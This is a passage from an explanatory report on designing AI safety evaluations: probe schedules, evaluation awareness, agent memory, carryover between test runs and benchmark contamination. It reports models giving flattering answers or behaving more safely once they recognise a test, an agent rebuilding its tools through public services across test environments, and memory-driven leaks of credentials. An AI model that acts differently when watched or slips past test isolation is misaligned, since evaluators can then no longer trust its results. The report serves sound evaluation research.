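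Chance could also explain the disagreement. The monthly comparison is based on 59 reported cases in each group. The programme's apparent effect was about 1.6 percentage points larger in the monthly survey, with an interval from just above zero to 3.2 if the two surveys are treated as independent. The size of the disagreement is therefore very uncertain.

An AI company would face the same problem if its safety team ran a long test every month and its operations team ran a short automated check twice a year. If only the monthly test showed that a new rule works, the company couldn't tell whether frequency caused the disagreement. To find out, it would have to give one team's test on both schedules, with the same questions and scoring.

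### Replacing a continuous baseline with occasional probes

Psychologists who study a few people in detail often use a *multiple-baseline design*. The researcher measures several behaviours repeatedly, introduces the intervention for one behaviour at a time, and checks whether each behaviour changes only after its own intervention begins. If a child's counting, reading and writing each improve just after lessons in that skill begin, an outside event is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to happen three times at the right moments. The drawback is that the researcher may test the last skill dozens of times before lessons in it begin, and those tests might teach the skill or make the child stop trying.

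Horner and Baer (1978), in *Multiple-Probe Technique*, proposed replacing most of those measurements with occasional probes for skills that people learn in a sequence of steps. The researcher probes every step once at the start and again each time the learner masters a step. Just before teaching a new step, the researcher also measures it over several consecutive sessions to get what Horner and Baer called a "true" baseline. They recommended the technique when continuous measurement might change the behaviour, when it is impractical, or when the researcher has strong reasons to expect the behaviour to stay the same without training.

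Suppose a company wants to add three safety rules to an agent that remembers earlier tasks, one each on days 8, 15 and 22. With daily probes, the agent would take the third rule's test 21 times before the company added that rule. With the multiple-probe technique, the evaluator could run the test six times, on day 1, on days 11 and 18 (after the first and second rules, respectively, have taken effect), and on days 19 to 21.

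With occasional probes, the evaluator loses information about what happened between them. If an unannounced model update on day 13 makes the agent more cautious in general, daily probes will show a jump in caution two days before the second rule. Occasional probes will show only that something changed between days 11 and 18, so the evaluator might conclude that the second rule had affected behaviour it wasn't meant to affect.

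Short baselines also make trends hard to judge. Three scores from an unchanging system will rise steadily by chance one time in six, since only one of the six possible orders is ascending. For five scores, the chance is one in 120. So if the three scores before the third rule go up, the evaluator can't be confident that the agent was already improving. More consecutive probes would help, but they bring back some of the repeated testing that the technique was meant to avoid.

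### Many questions in one prompt

The best-known evidence on grouping questions in language models comes from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024). It gave eight models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 questions, with a new session for each batch. The models rated each item from 1 to 5, and these ratings gave scores for the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

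The answers became more flattering as the number of questions per prompt increased. GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 with one question per prompt to 4.20 with twenty, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change over the five traits was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. All eight models' scores changed in the same direction. The next table gives results for some of the models, including how often they identified five randomly chosen items as part of a personality survey.

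| Model | Change from 1 to 10 questions per prompt, in human standard deviations | Identified the survey from five items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.06 | Over 90% |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 | Over 90% |
| Claude 3 | 0.62 (Opus), 0.29 (Haiku) | Over 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 45% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 | 55% |

All these models are now obsolete, so the figures are a reason to check newer models but don't show how much their answers will change. (The paper's stated experiment dates, August to December 2023, also can't be right for Claude 3, whose version names include a February 2024 date.) Sandhan and colleagues' 2025 study likewise found that personality scores differed when models answered all the items in one session, though its models are old too.

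Salecha and colleagues tested several explanations for the shift. Rewording the items made little difference, so the models were probably not just repeating memorised answers. Randomising the order of the items also made little difference. When they reworded every item so that agreement meant *less* of the trait, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. A model that merely agreed with everything would have shifted the other way, so a tendency to agree may explain part of the effect but can't explain all of it.

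Carryover remains a possible explanation. In a larger batch, the model sees more questions, but it also gives most of its answers after earlier ones, and randomizing the order doesn't change that. An evaluator could separate the two effects by showing the model all twenty questions and asking it to answer only one. If that answer is as flattering as it is in a full batch, seeing the questions is enough to produce the effect without any earlier answers.

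It is also unclear whether the single-question answers are the honest ones. With one question per prompt, GPT-4's scores on four of the five traits were within about a third of a point of 3, the middle of the scale. It may have avoided committing itself when given a single question and answered in character when given a whole questionnaire. Neither score is a good substitute for observing the model in realistic conversations if the goal is to know how it will behave with users.

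### Whether fewer probes help

Grouping twenty questions changes the answers a lot, but smaller batches or shorter conversations may not help much. *AMEL* had models judge items after a history of earlier judgments, and reports about the same effect after 5 turns as after 50. On that evidence, cutting a test from 50 questions to 5 would do little to reduce carryover.

The two studies agree more than they first appear to, since both results are what one would expect if the first few probes have most of the effect and later ones add little. In Salecha and colleagues' study, GPT-4's personality scores changed by an average of 0.71 points when the number of questions per prompt rose from 1 to 10, and by 0.82 points when it rose from 1 to 20, so nearly nine-tenths of the change had occurred by 10 questions. The comparison is rough because *AMEL* added turns to a conversation, while Salecha and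 colleagues added questions to a prompt.

An evaluator who compares 10, 20 and 50 earlier probes may find no difference and conclude that testing has no effect, when the full effect was already present at 10. It is better to include zero, several small numbers such as 1, 2 and 5, and one number as large as the real test uses. If the results level off after five probes and the items must share a conversation, the evaluator may as well keep the longer test, because cutting it to 10 or 20 probes would not reduce the effect much.

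### Measuring whether a model recognises the test

Salecha and colleagues attribute the flattering answers to evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognizes it is being tested. More questions give the model more clues that it is taking a personality test, and it may then answer like a test-taker who wants to look good. As evidence, they found that when they told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, its answers shifted even with a single question, by about as much as when five questions shared a prompt.

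This is suggestive, but a model might identify a questionnaire without recognising that it is itself being evaluated. People often describe themselves flatteringly in personality tests, and a model trained on human writing could simply reproduce that pattern. The link between recognition and bias in the table is also loose. Claude 3 identified the survey about twice as often as GPT-3.5, but Claude 3 Haiku's answers shifted less than GPT-3.5's, assuming the recognition figure applies to both versions of Claude 3.

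A model may be able to identify a test when asked, yet not use that information when it answers the test. Asking the model whether it recognises a test is also a probe, and it introduces the idea of a test into the conversation, so an evaluator should ask in a separate branch and discard that branch afterward.

An evaluator can instead read the reasoning that some models write before they answer and count how often it mentions a test. This avoids prompting the model, but a low count does not show that recognition had no influence, because the model's answers could depend on signs of a test that its written reasoning never mentions.

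A third method is to train a classifier on the model's internal states to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. (Researchers usually call this classifier a "linear probe", which is unrelated to the probes discussed here.) The classifier can detect information that the model does not state, but it may learn the wrong distinction. Test prompts often have lettered options and strict instructions about answer format, which users' messages usually lack, so a classifier could separate the two perfectly by layout alone.

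The evaluator can check for this by rewriting test questions as ordinary messages and formatting real users' requests like exam questions. The invented figures below show how often a classifier labels each kind of prompt as a test.

| Source of the request | Laid out like an exam | Written like a user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 20% |
| Real user | 85% | 15% |

The classifier mostly responds to layout. Its output changes by 70 percentage points when the layout changes and by only 5 when the source changes. An evaluator who compared only exam-style tests with ordinary messages would miss this, because the rates of 90% and 15% would make the classifier seem excellent.

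Even a good measure of recognition would not show that recognition caused the change in answers, because recognition and flattering answers could both increase with the number of probes without either causing the other. To test for causation, the evaluator can fix the number of probes and change only the clues that the prompt comes from a test, for example by removing the name of a well-known benchmark or replacing an obviously fictional company with a realistic one. If the answers change, the clue affected them. If they don't, the model may have ignored the clue, or the remaining probes may already have made the test obvious, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison in a session with only one probe.

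## Testing agents that keep memory or leave traces

Many agents save notes about their work and leave files, accounts and web pages behind. Opening a new conversation doesn't remove these.

### How stored work gets into a new conversation

An agent's memory is usually text stored outside the model. After each task, the software that runs the agent saves a transcript or a summary. When a new request arrives, the software selects some of the stored text and adds it to the prompt.

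Suppose an agent answers twenty safety test questions on Monday, each in a separate conversation. On Tuesday, a user asks it to tidy a folder. The agent's memory software finds three of Monday's questions that resemble the request, all about deleting files, and adds them and the agent's answers to the prompt. The user sees only an empty chat window.

How long a probe can influence an agent depends on the type of memory. A short-term memory returns only the latest few items, so a day of ordinary work may push the probes out. A long-term memory that searches by similarity keeps everything, and it can retrieve a probe a year later if someone asks a similar question. Some designs replace the original text with summaries, and a summary can blend a probe with ordinary work. OpenClaw, an agent that works directly on the user's computer, keeps its memory in plain text files that it reads and edits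 itself.

### Why a rising count of violations is not enough

Counting an agent's unsafe replies over months of work doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the agent's tasks can change over the same period. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001. The running total of violations rose as the agent's memory filled, but it also rose for an agent with no memory. Enron was approaching collapse, so the volume of email was surging and the topics were becoming more sensitive.

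Suppose an agent mishandles 12% of sensitive emails with memory and 10% without it, and the number of sensitive emails grows from 50 a month to 200. Monthly violations rise from 6 to 24 with memory and from 5 to 20 without it. Both figures quadruple, although the effect of memory on each email has not changed. A running total is even less informative, because it can't fall even if the agent improves.

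### The same probes at different memory lengths

To remove this problem, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test questions fixed and varied only how much earlier work the agent had stored. They used Enron mailboxes and two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. For every type of memory, they followed these steps:

1. Empty the agent's memory, then give it the first *ℓ* tasks and let it store them as usual.
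2. Save a snapshot of the memory.
3. Give the agent a fixed set of 40 *read-only probes*. The agent can retrieve stored work to answer them, but the software does not write the probes or the answers back into memory.
4. Give the same probes to the same model, with the same settings but no memory.
5. Repeat with a larger *ℓ*, in steps of 200 tasks.

Without the read-only rule, earlier probes would soon contaminate later results. A stream of 4,000 tasks has 20 checkpoints, so by the last one the memory would hold 760 old probes, including 19 copies of each question with the agent's earlier answers. A search for similar items would probably return those copies first. Blocking new entries may not be enough, because a memory system can also record when it last retrieved an item and rank that item differently afterward. The safest method is to restore the snapshot after every probe, which also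 lets the evaluator pair the runs as in the four-group design.

The runs without memory also provide a check on the experiment. They retrieve nothing, so their violation rate should be the same at every *ℓ*, apart from chance. If it varies by more than chance would explain, something other than memory has changed, such as the model behind the endpoint.

### Deciding whether memory caused a violation

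Al-Tawaha and colleagues count a violation as caused by memory when three conditions hold:

- An automated judge (another language model) rates the answer given with memory as unsafe.
- The judge rates the matching answer without memory as safe.
- The unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved.

In one example, the memory system read two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, and stored a summary giving the range as £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. No email had promised that figure, and the agent's only basis for it was the stored summary.

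The paper states the rule inconsistently. In an appendix, the answer must be unsafe, the unsafe content must be absent from the request, and the judge must quote matching text from the agent's memory, but the comparison with a run without memory is optional. The two rules can give different results, for example when an agent approves a student's waiver without authority in both runs but copies the details from memory in the run that has it.

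Comparing one answer with memory to one without can also mislead, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer 20% of the time whether or not it has memory. In 16% of pairs (0.20 × 0.80), the answer with memory will be unsafe and the other safe, which satisfies the first two conditions. The reverse will happen in another 16%. Requiring the content to be traced to memory removes some of these false cases, but a system that retrieves many items will often retrieve something that matches. An evaluator should therefore report the rates of both kinds of mismatched pair and the difference between them, which is zero here.

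### Results by memory type

The table gives the rates of memory-caused violations in the two simulated offices for five of the eight types of memory.

| Memory type | What it retrieves for a new request | Rate as memory grew |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | The latest few items, whatever their subject | Stayed flat, often between 10% and 20% |
| Long-term memory | The most similar items, word for word | Rose, reaching about 30% to 50% across these four types |
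| Self-Controlled Memory | Similar items, often as summaries | |
| Generative Agents | Items ranked by recency, importance and similarity | |
| MemTree | Items and summaries from a tree that groups related material | |

The ordering was the same in the Enron mailboxes, but the rates were lower, between about 5% and 15%. With 40 probes, that is only two to six violations at each checkpoint, so small differences between memory types mean little there.

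Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the differences to how widely a memory searches and how much it summarises. The results fit the first explanation better. A wide search is more likely to find another patient's record or an outdated address, while a short-term memory can't retrieve anything old. The evidence for summarising is weaker, because long-term memory is in the steeper group but makes no summaries. The paper also names Generative Agents as a design that often retrieves summaries, yet scores it only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The severance example shows that summaries can cause violations, but comparing eight designs that differ in many ways can't establish how much summaries matter in general.

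The upward trend could also have come from the order of the tasks, such as a run of sensitive cases late in the stream. The researchers kept *ℓ* and the probes fixed and changed only the order in which the agent had met the tasks. They first shuffled blocks of 50 tasks, keeping the tasks within each block in order, and the trend largely remained. They then shuffled every task individually. Several types of memory still became less safe as they filled, though MemTree's rates dropped substantially, probably because its tree depends on which items arrive close together. The stored content therefore seems to matter more than the order in which it arrived. Anyone repeating this test should shuffle only the first *ℓ* tasks, because shuffling the whole stream before taking the first *ℓ* would also change which tasks the agent had seen.

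### How far to trust the rates

These figures do not estimate how often deployed agents commit violations. The researchers drew one set of probes at random from harmless requests and another, as a stress test, from requests that had produced a violation with at least one type of memory in a pilot. The random set showed the same upward trend, but at lower rates.

The automated judge also attributed too many violations to memory. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers. The judge had attributed a violation to memory in 161 of them (18.8% of all pairs). The annotator agreed in only 81 (9.5%) and found none that the judge had missed. For the university registrar, the annotator agreed with fewer than a third of the judge's attributions.

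Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these mistakes inflate the rates equally at every memory length and so can't create a false trend. Their audit gives some reason to doubt this. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of the 772 safe answers given without memory (4.5%), but 112 of the 678 given with it (16.5%). If adding memory makes false alarms more common, the rate might keep rising as memory gets longer. Counting false alarms separately at each length would show whether it does.

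Better evidence for the trend comes from an experiment that needed no judge. The researchers planted unique strings in the credential files of OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, and checked whether those strings appeared in the agent's replies, the files it wrote or its log of tool calls. Each of 20 probes asked the agent to follow a workflow note it had written earlier. The researchers kept the note the same and added between zero and 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer work to the memory. Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform tested, including those with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The sizes of the increases are less certain. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw and reached 30% on SecLaw, a difference of only four probes.

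The researchers suggest two explanations for this result. A longer memory may distract the model from its safety instructions, or routine talk about settings and services may make it less careful with credentials. An evaluator can't tell these apart by comparing a full memory with an empty one, and needs to test a memory of the same length about something else, such as gardening.

### Why an empty memory is not the only control needed

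*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used such a control to test whether personal preferences in an agent's memory affect unrelated professional work. In one scenario, the agent must choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue, and its memory records that the user skims novels, which should not affect the choice.

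Each of 105 scenarios ran with no memory, with five or six biased memories, and with the same number of neutral ones. The neutral memories described everyday life and matched the biased ones in structure, format, length and detail, but expressed no relevant preference. For both the biased and the neutral condition, the researchers calculated a degradation rate:

*r* = critical settings that changed to a worse value than in the run without memory / all critical settings.

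They then subtracted the neutral rate from the biased rate to get the drift caused by the biased content. For GPT-5.4, this was 0.50 − 0.07 = 0.43. Across eight models, the biased rates ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, the neutral rates from 0.05 to 0.12, and the differences from 0.33 to 0.78.

The neutral rate includes chance variation as well as the effect of having a memory. Even two runs without memory would sometimes choose different settings, and some of those changes would be for the worse. Subtracting the neutral rate removes both this variation and any general effect of the extra text. To find out how much each contributes, an evaluator can compare two sets of runs without memory, which differ only by chance.

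Subtracting the baseline matters most when the effect is small. When Dabas and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 biased memories that were written for other scenarios and shared no wording with the request, the drift fell from 0.43 to 0.18. Failing to subtract a baseline of several points would distort the lower figure considerably. The larger figures also describe a worst case, because the researchers used software to rewrite each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The results show that models are susceptible to drift, but not how often it happens in practice.

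An evaluator can use the same three conditions to find out whether earlier testing has changed an agent. In the invented file-management example, suppose the pretest reaches the agent through its memory, and the evaluator adds a group whose memory contains ordinary tasks. All the agents in the table have the rule against deletion.

| Memory before the posttest | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Twenty safety probes | 6% |
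| Twenty ordinary tasks of similar length | 11% |
| Empty | 14% |

The pretested agents are 8 points safer than those with an empty memory, but 3 of those points come from having any memory at all, and only the other 5 depend on the memory being about safety tests. If the deployed system will have months of ordinary work in its memory, the middle row may be a better guide to its behaviour than the bottom one.

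The ordinary tasks have to be neutral with respect to the behaviour under test, unlike the balanced judgments in *AMEL*. They should also go through the agent's real memory software instead of straight into the prompt. Dabas and colleagues found that three widely used memory systems often dropped the context when storing a preference, so a remark about someone's private life came back as a general instruction.

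### Freezing memory and restoring it

To measure how well an agent learns from experience, evaluators usually let it update its memory on training tasks, then freeze the memory during the test. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, did this over ten rounds, testing the agent on held-out tasks after each round of training. They also froze related state, including a log of which ways of using memory had worked, which the agent consults before each task. If they had frozen only the stored tasks, test results could still have entered the log and changed how the agent approached the next test.

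Deleting the test entries afterward is not a reliable substitute for freezing. Wang and colleagues describe how a mistaken rule can return after it is deleted. The rule influences how the agent carries out a task, the agent stores a record of that task, and it later infers the same rule from the record. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with this process but doesn't prove it. The possibility is still a good reason to restore a snapshot from before the test instead of searching the memory for entries to delete.

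Read-only probes are unsuitable for studying what happens when an agent stores its answers. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mixture of correct and misleading memories, asked related questions in three rounds, and added each answer to the memory. In some runs they also stored feedback from a simulated user who rewarded risky shortcuts. In tasks that involved tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 73.5% in the first round to 94.0% in the third with that feedback, and from 75.9% to 84.3% without it. But the questions differed between rounds, so the rates might have risen because the later questions were harder. To check this, an evaluator can give the third-round questions to a copy of the agent that still has its original memory.

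### Traces outside the agent

An earlier run can affect an agent's test result even if the agent has no memory, because the run can leave changes in the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a test as the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the evaluator checks whether the reservation exists in the database. If that reservation is still there when the next run begins, the next agent could pass the same test without booking anything.

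An agent can leave traces in files, caches, login credentials, accounts, shared databases and public web pages. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which one agent left instructions and other material that agents in later runs found and used. It also cites OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of an agent that used public services to rebuild its tools across a series of short-lived test environments. These cases show that material can carry over between runs or test environments, but not how often this happens.

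Casheekar and Tangirala then demonstrated how a reset can fail. They replayed fixed actions, without a model, in pairs of runs. In the first run, a program asked a service to change a value after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. The second run started with a clean task and set its own value in the same service. With no delay, the second run overwrote the change and its result was unaffected. With any delay, the change arrived after the second run had begun and altered its result. This happened in all 150 pairs with a delay, out of 200 pairs in total. When the researchers gave each run its own storage, or waited for the change to finish before resetting and checking the value, none of 200 pairs was affected. The 75% failure rate depends on the chosen delays and doesn't predict how often real tests fail. The experiment does show that a reset can come too early, because work that the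 agent started may still be in progress.

Public web pages are harder to deal with because an evaluator can't restore the internet from a snapshot. *Search-Time Data Contamination* reports that, for about 3% of questions on three well-known tests, agents with web search found the question and its correct answer on Hugging Face. Their accuracy on those questions fell once the researchers blocked the site. The agents found these answers in published datasets, not in traces of earlier runs, but an agent that posted its solution in a public code repository would give later agents the same shortcut.

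Reused and new environments can also differ in ways that could be mistaken for an effect of earlier testing. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that user names, file paths and directory names in a test environment can change what an agent does, so a folder called "safety_test_old" might affect its behavior. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. An evaluator comparing reused and new environments should give both the same user, file and directory names and the same computing resources.

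### A reset check

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* advises evaluators to clear all old data and state before each new task. Evaluators can check that the clearing works before they run the real test.

1. List every place where a run can leave something, including the agent's memory, its working folder, caches, databases, accounts, credentials and outside services.
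2. Build the environment twice from a clean state and compare the two copies. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) does this for files, calendars, reminders, notes and email. Differences that appear here, such as timestamps, do not come from earlier runs.
3. Write a script that leaves a different random string in each place on the list, and run it once. A script is better than an agent for this, because an agent might not write to all of them.
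4. Wait until every operation that the script started has finished, failed or been cancelled, then reset the environment.
5. Search for the strings using the same tools and permissions that the agent will have. Compare the agent's memory with its original snapshot as well, since a summary could preserve the content of an entry without its random string.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 without the reset. The search should now find every string. If it doesn't, the clean result in step 5 may only mean that the search doesn't work.

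One success is weak evidence that the reset is reliable. If an evaluator repeats the check *n* times and never finds a string, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The exact limits are about 14% after 20 clean resets and 1.5% after 200. For a long test, a shorter version of the check is worth adding before each run. *Gym-Anything* (2026), for example, includes leftover result files in its checklist for accepting an environment.

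Some places on the list cannot be reset. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents over several sessions, states that it isolates the agent's files but not its network connection. If file isolation is unavailable, the test records a failure instead of running the agent unprotected. An evaluator whose agents need the live web can block sites where the agents could leave answers or find earlier ones, and log everything the agents post. If an agent does find something left by an earlier run, the two runs are not independent, and the evaluator should count them as one unit in the analysis.

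## Testing a model before and after training

A pretest doesn't change a language model's weights, because only training does. Suppose a laboratory tests a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights, then gives it safety training and tests the result in fresh sessions. If the laboratory didn't use the pretest's questions or results, it would have ended up with an equivalent model without the pretest.

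The pretest can still affect later results if its questions or transcripts enter the training data, if training rewards good performance on similar tests, or if developers use test scores to choose which checkpoint to release.

### Test questions in the training data

A model that has trained on a test's questions may recall the answers instead of working them out, a problem known as *contamination*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a well-known case, SWE-bench Verified, which is a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. The model has to fix a reported issue in the code, and tests that it can't see check whether the fix works.

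OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that developers had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. It gave GPT-5 each problem's official fix and let it change its approach over 15 turns. An AI judge rated how much specific information each model revealed, and another judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so after seeing only a problem's identifier.

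OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. The 31 suspicious solutions make up 6.2% of the test, so if recall explained all of them, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score, plus whatever it added on easier problems. The audit also doesn't show that earlier evaluations caused the exposure. The problems and their solutions were already public, and many companies train on public code.

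The effect can be larger when a model has just trained on the test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. The clean copy was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and the contaminated copy on 10,000 ordinary examples and three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated copy's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. On one mathematics competition, the contaminated copy scored 40.0% and the clean one 21.7%, but both scored 77.5% on another, so training on a test's questions doesn't always raise the score.

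### Checking with new questions

Evaluators usually can't inspect a company's training data, but they can compare a model's score on published questions with its score on questions it can't have seen. Psychologists use the term *alternate forms* for two versions of a test that measure the same thing with different questions. If a model scores 70% on the published form and 60% on a newly written one, contamination may explain the difference, or the new questions may be harder.

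The evaluator therefore has to *equate* the forms, which means working out how much of the score difference comes from difficulty. One way is to give both forms to a model whose training ended before either was published. If this model scores 55% on the published form and 50% on the new one, the new form is about 5 points harder, and contamination may explain the other 5 of the 10 points. This estimate is approximate because the older model is probably weaker and may struggle with different questions.

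The replacement for SWE-bench Verified shows why equating matters. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The audit of SWE-bench Verified had found flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 difficult problems it examined, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If a model without inside knowledge always failed the flawed problems, its maximum score would be about 84% on SWE-bench Verified and 70% on SWE-bench Pro, so a 14-point drop between the two would not be evidence of contamination.

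Small changes in wording can also greatly change the results of behavioural tests. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models whether they agreed with one of two reasonable choices, such as naming a cat Luna instead of Willow. The models agreed about 25 percentage points more often when the question ended in "maybe?" than when it ended in "right?". Part of this gap may arise because "maybe" makes a weaker claim. An evaluator who rewords a safety test to avoid contamination could easily introduce a difference of that size. Parikh recommends using new scenarios alongside the fixed public ones, so that results can still be compared with those of older models.

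To get comparable forms from the start, an evaluator can write all the questions together, assign half at random to each form, and keep one form secret. With 200 questions per form and a success rate of 60%, the two scores could still easily differ by up to 10 points by chance, even if the model had seen neither form. If the evaluator has a checkpoint from before the suspected exposure, giving it both forms removes most of this problem. The evaluator can then compare how much the model improved on each form, which matters more than whether the forms are equally hard.

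### Contamination that reappears after more training

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) ran an experiment much like Solomon's four-group design, with contamination in place of the pretest and further training as the intervention. They trained two copies of each of four open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on about 25 billion tokens of text. For one copy of each model, they inserted five repetitions of two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (programming problems), into the first 2 billion tokens.

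They then trained the copies further on data that contained neither test. They used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, for some copies and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded responses more likely, for others.

The contaminated copies' scores jumped when they encountered the test questions, then fell back almost to the level of the clean copies as training on other text continued. But after the further training that followed, the contaminated copies led by more than 2 points in all but one comparison, and by as much as 4. The effect of contamination therefore depended on the further training, which is an interaction. An evaluator who had compared only the earlier checkpoints would have concluded that the effect of the exposure had worn off.

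The researchers also used alternate tests that they had not put in the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated copies had an advantage only on the questions they had seen. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on the alternate tests, so they may have learned something useful from the exposure. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect this is partly because the inserted questions used exactly the same prompt format as the evaluation.

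These gaps are small for tests of this size. At 50% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the paper's method gives a margin of error of about 3.8 points for the gap between two copies, and the margin for the interaction would be about 5.4 points. The method ignores that both copies answered the same questions, which probably makes the margins too wide, but it also leaves out chance differences between training runs, which makes them too narrow. The similar results across models and tests are therefore better evidence than any single gap. The developers haven't published the models' original training data, so even the "clean" copies may have been trained on some of the questions.

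### Training that rewards good behaviour on tests

A model can learn to do well on safety tests without training on their questions. Suppose a developer rewards a model for refusing dangerous requests, but all the training requests look like test questions. The model may learn to refuse when a request looks like a test, while its behavior in ordinary conversations changes much less. Rising evaluation awareness during training would be a sign of this.

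Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, looked for such a rise in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer publishes checkpoints from every stage of training. They ran 444 safety prompts eight times at each checkpoint and counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. After the initial training on general text, about 1.2% of the reasoning did. The rate rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, then rose by about half during reinforcement learning.

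The rise during supervised fine-tuning probably came from imitation. The developer trained the model on responses from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of the safety-prompt responses that the researchers checked mentioned a possible test. The rise during reinforcement learning is harder to explain, because the developer did not release the model's attempts from that stage.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested the same family on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of answers with any sign of stated awareness rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 3.4% after it and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. It did not fall after the stage with paired answers. These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when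 in doubt. On a scale of 0 to 100, the judge scored 57% to 67% of the trained models' answers above zero. Both scales show an increase after fine-tuning, but its size differs so much between them that at least one must be a poor measure of stated awareness.

Heidari and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues (2025) from Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which stated awareness increased considerably during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before the model had any training against scheming. Awareness can therefore rise without training on safety tests.

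Greater awareness of being tested doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. Comparing all the runs that mention a test with all those that don't is a poor way to check, because the requests that make a model suspicious are often the ones it would refuse anyway. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared refusal rates between runs of the same question that did and didn't mention a test. The difference seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next.

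They also cite a 2026 study by Aranguri and Bloom, in which models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of runs and refused 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even if mentioning a test caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall refusal rate by at most 0.06 × 18 ≈ 1.1 points. Doubling the rate of mentions from 3% to 6% would raise the refusal rate by about half a point. Stated awareness alone would therefore have distorted these scores very little, though the distortion could be larger in tests that models recognise more often.

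Experiments on whether awareness of being tested makes models behave more safely have produced conflicting results. Heidari and colleagues report that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted statements about being tested into models' reasoning and found only a limited effect. Aranguri and Bloom found that this awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues found that it reduced covert actions. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work, and the models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. That result is the most worrying for an evaluator, because counting how often the models mentioned a test would not have detected the problem.

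### Whether earlier training changes later learning

Earlier rewards may also change how quickly a model learns from later training. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tested this by adapting a classic experiment with pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks but couldn't stop them. Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Each copy played a game 512 times, answering A or B twice in a row each time.

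In the first experiment, one copy in each of eight pairs usually got a reward when it answered B and then A. Its partner got the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new version of the game. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers gained an average of 4.0 points more expected reward than their partners (95% interval 2.8 to 5.2), and they gained more in every pair. The difference was 3.0 points with eight other starting checkpoints and 3.9 points with four starting checkpoints of a model about three times as large.

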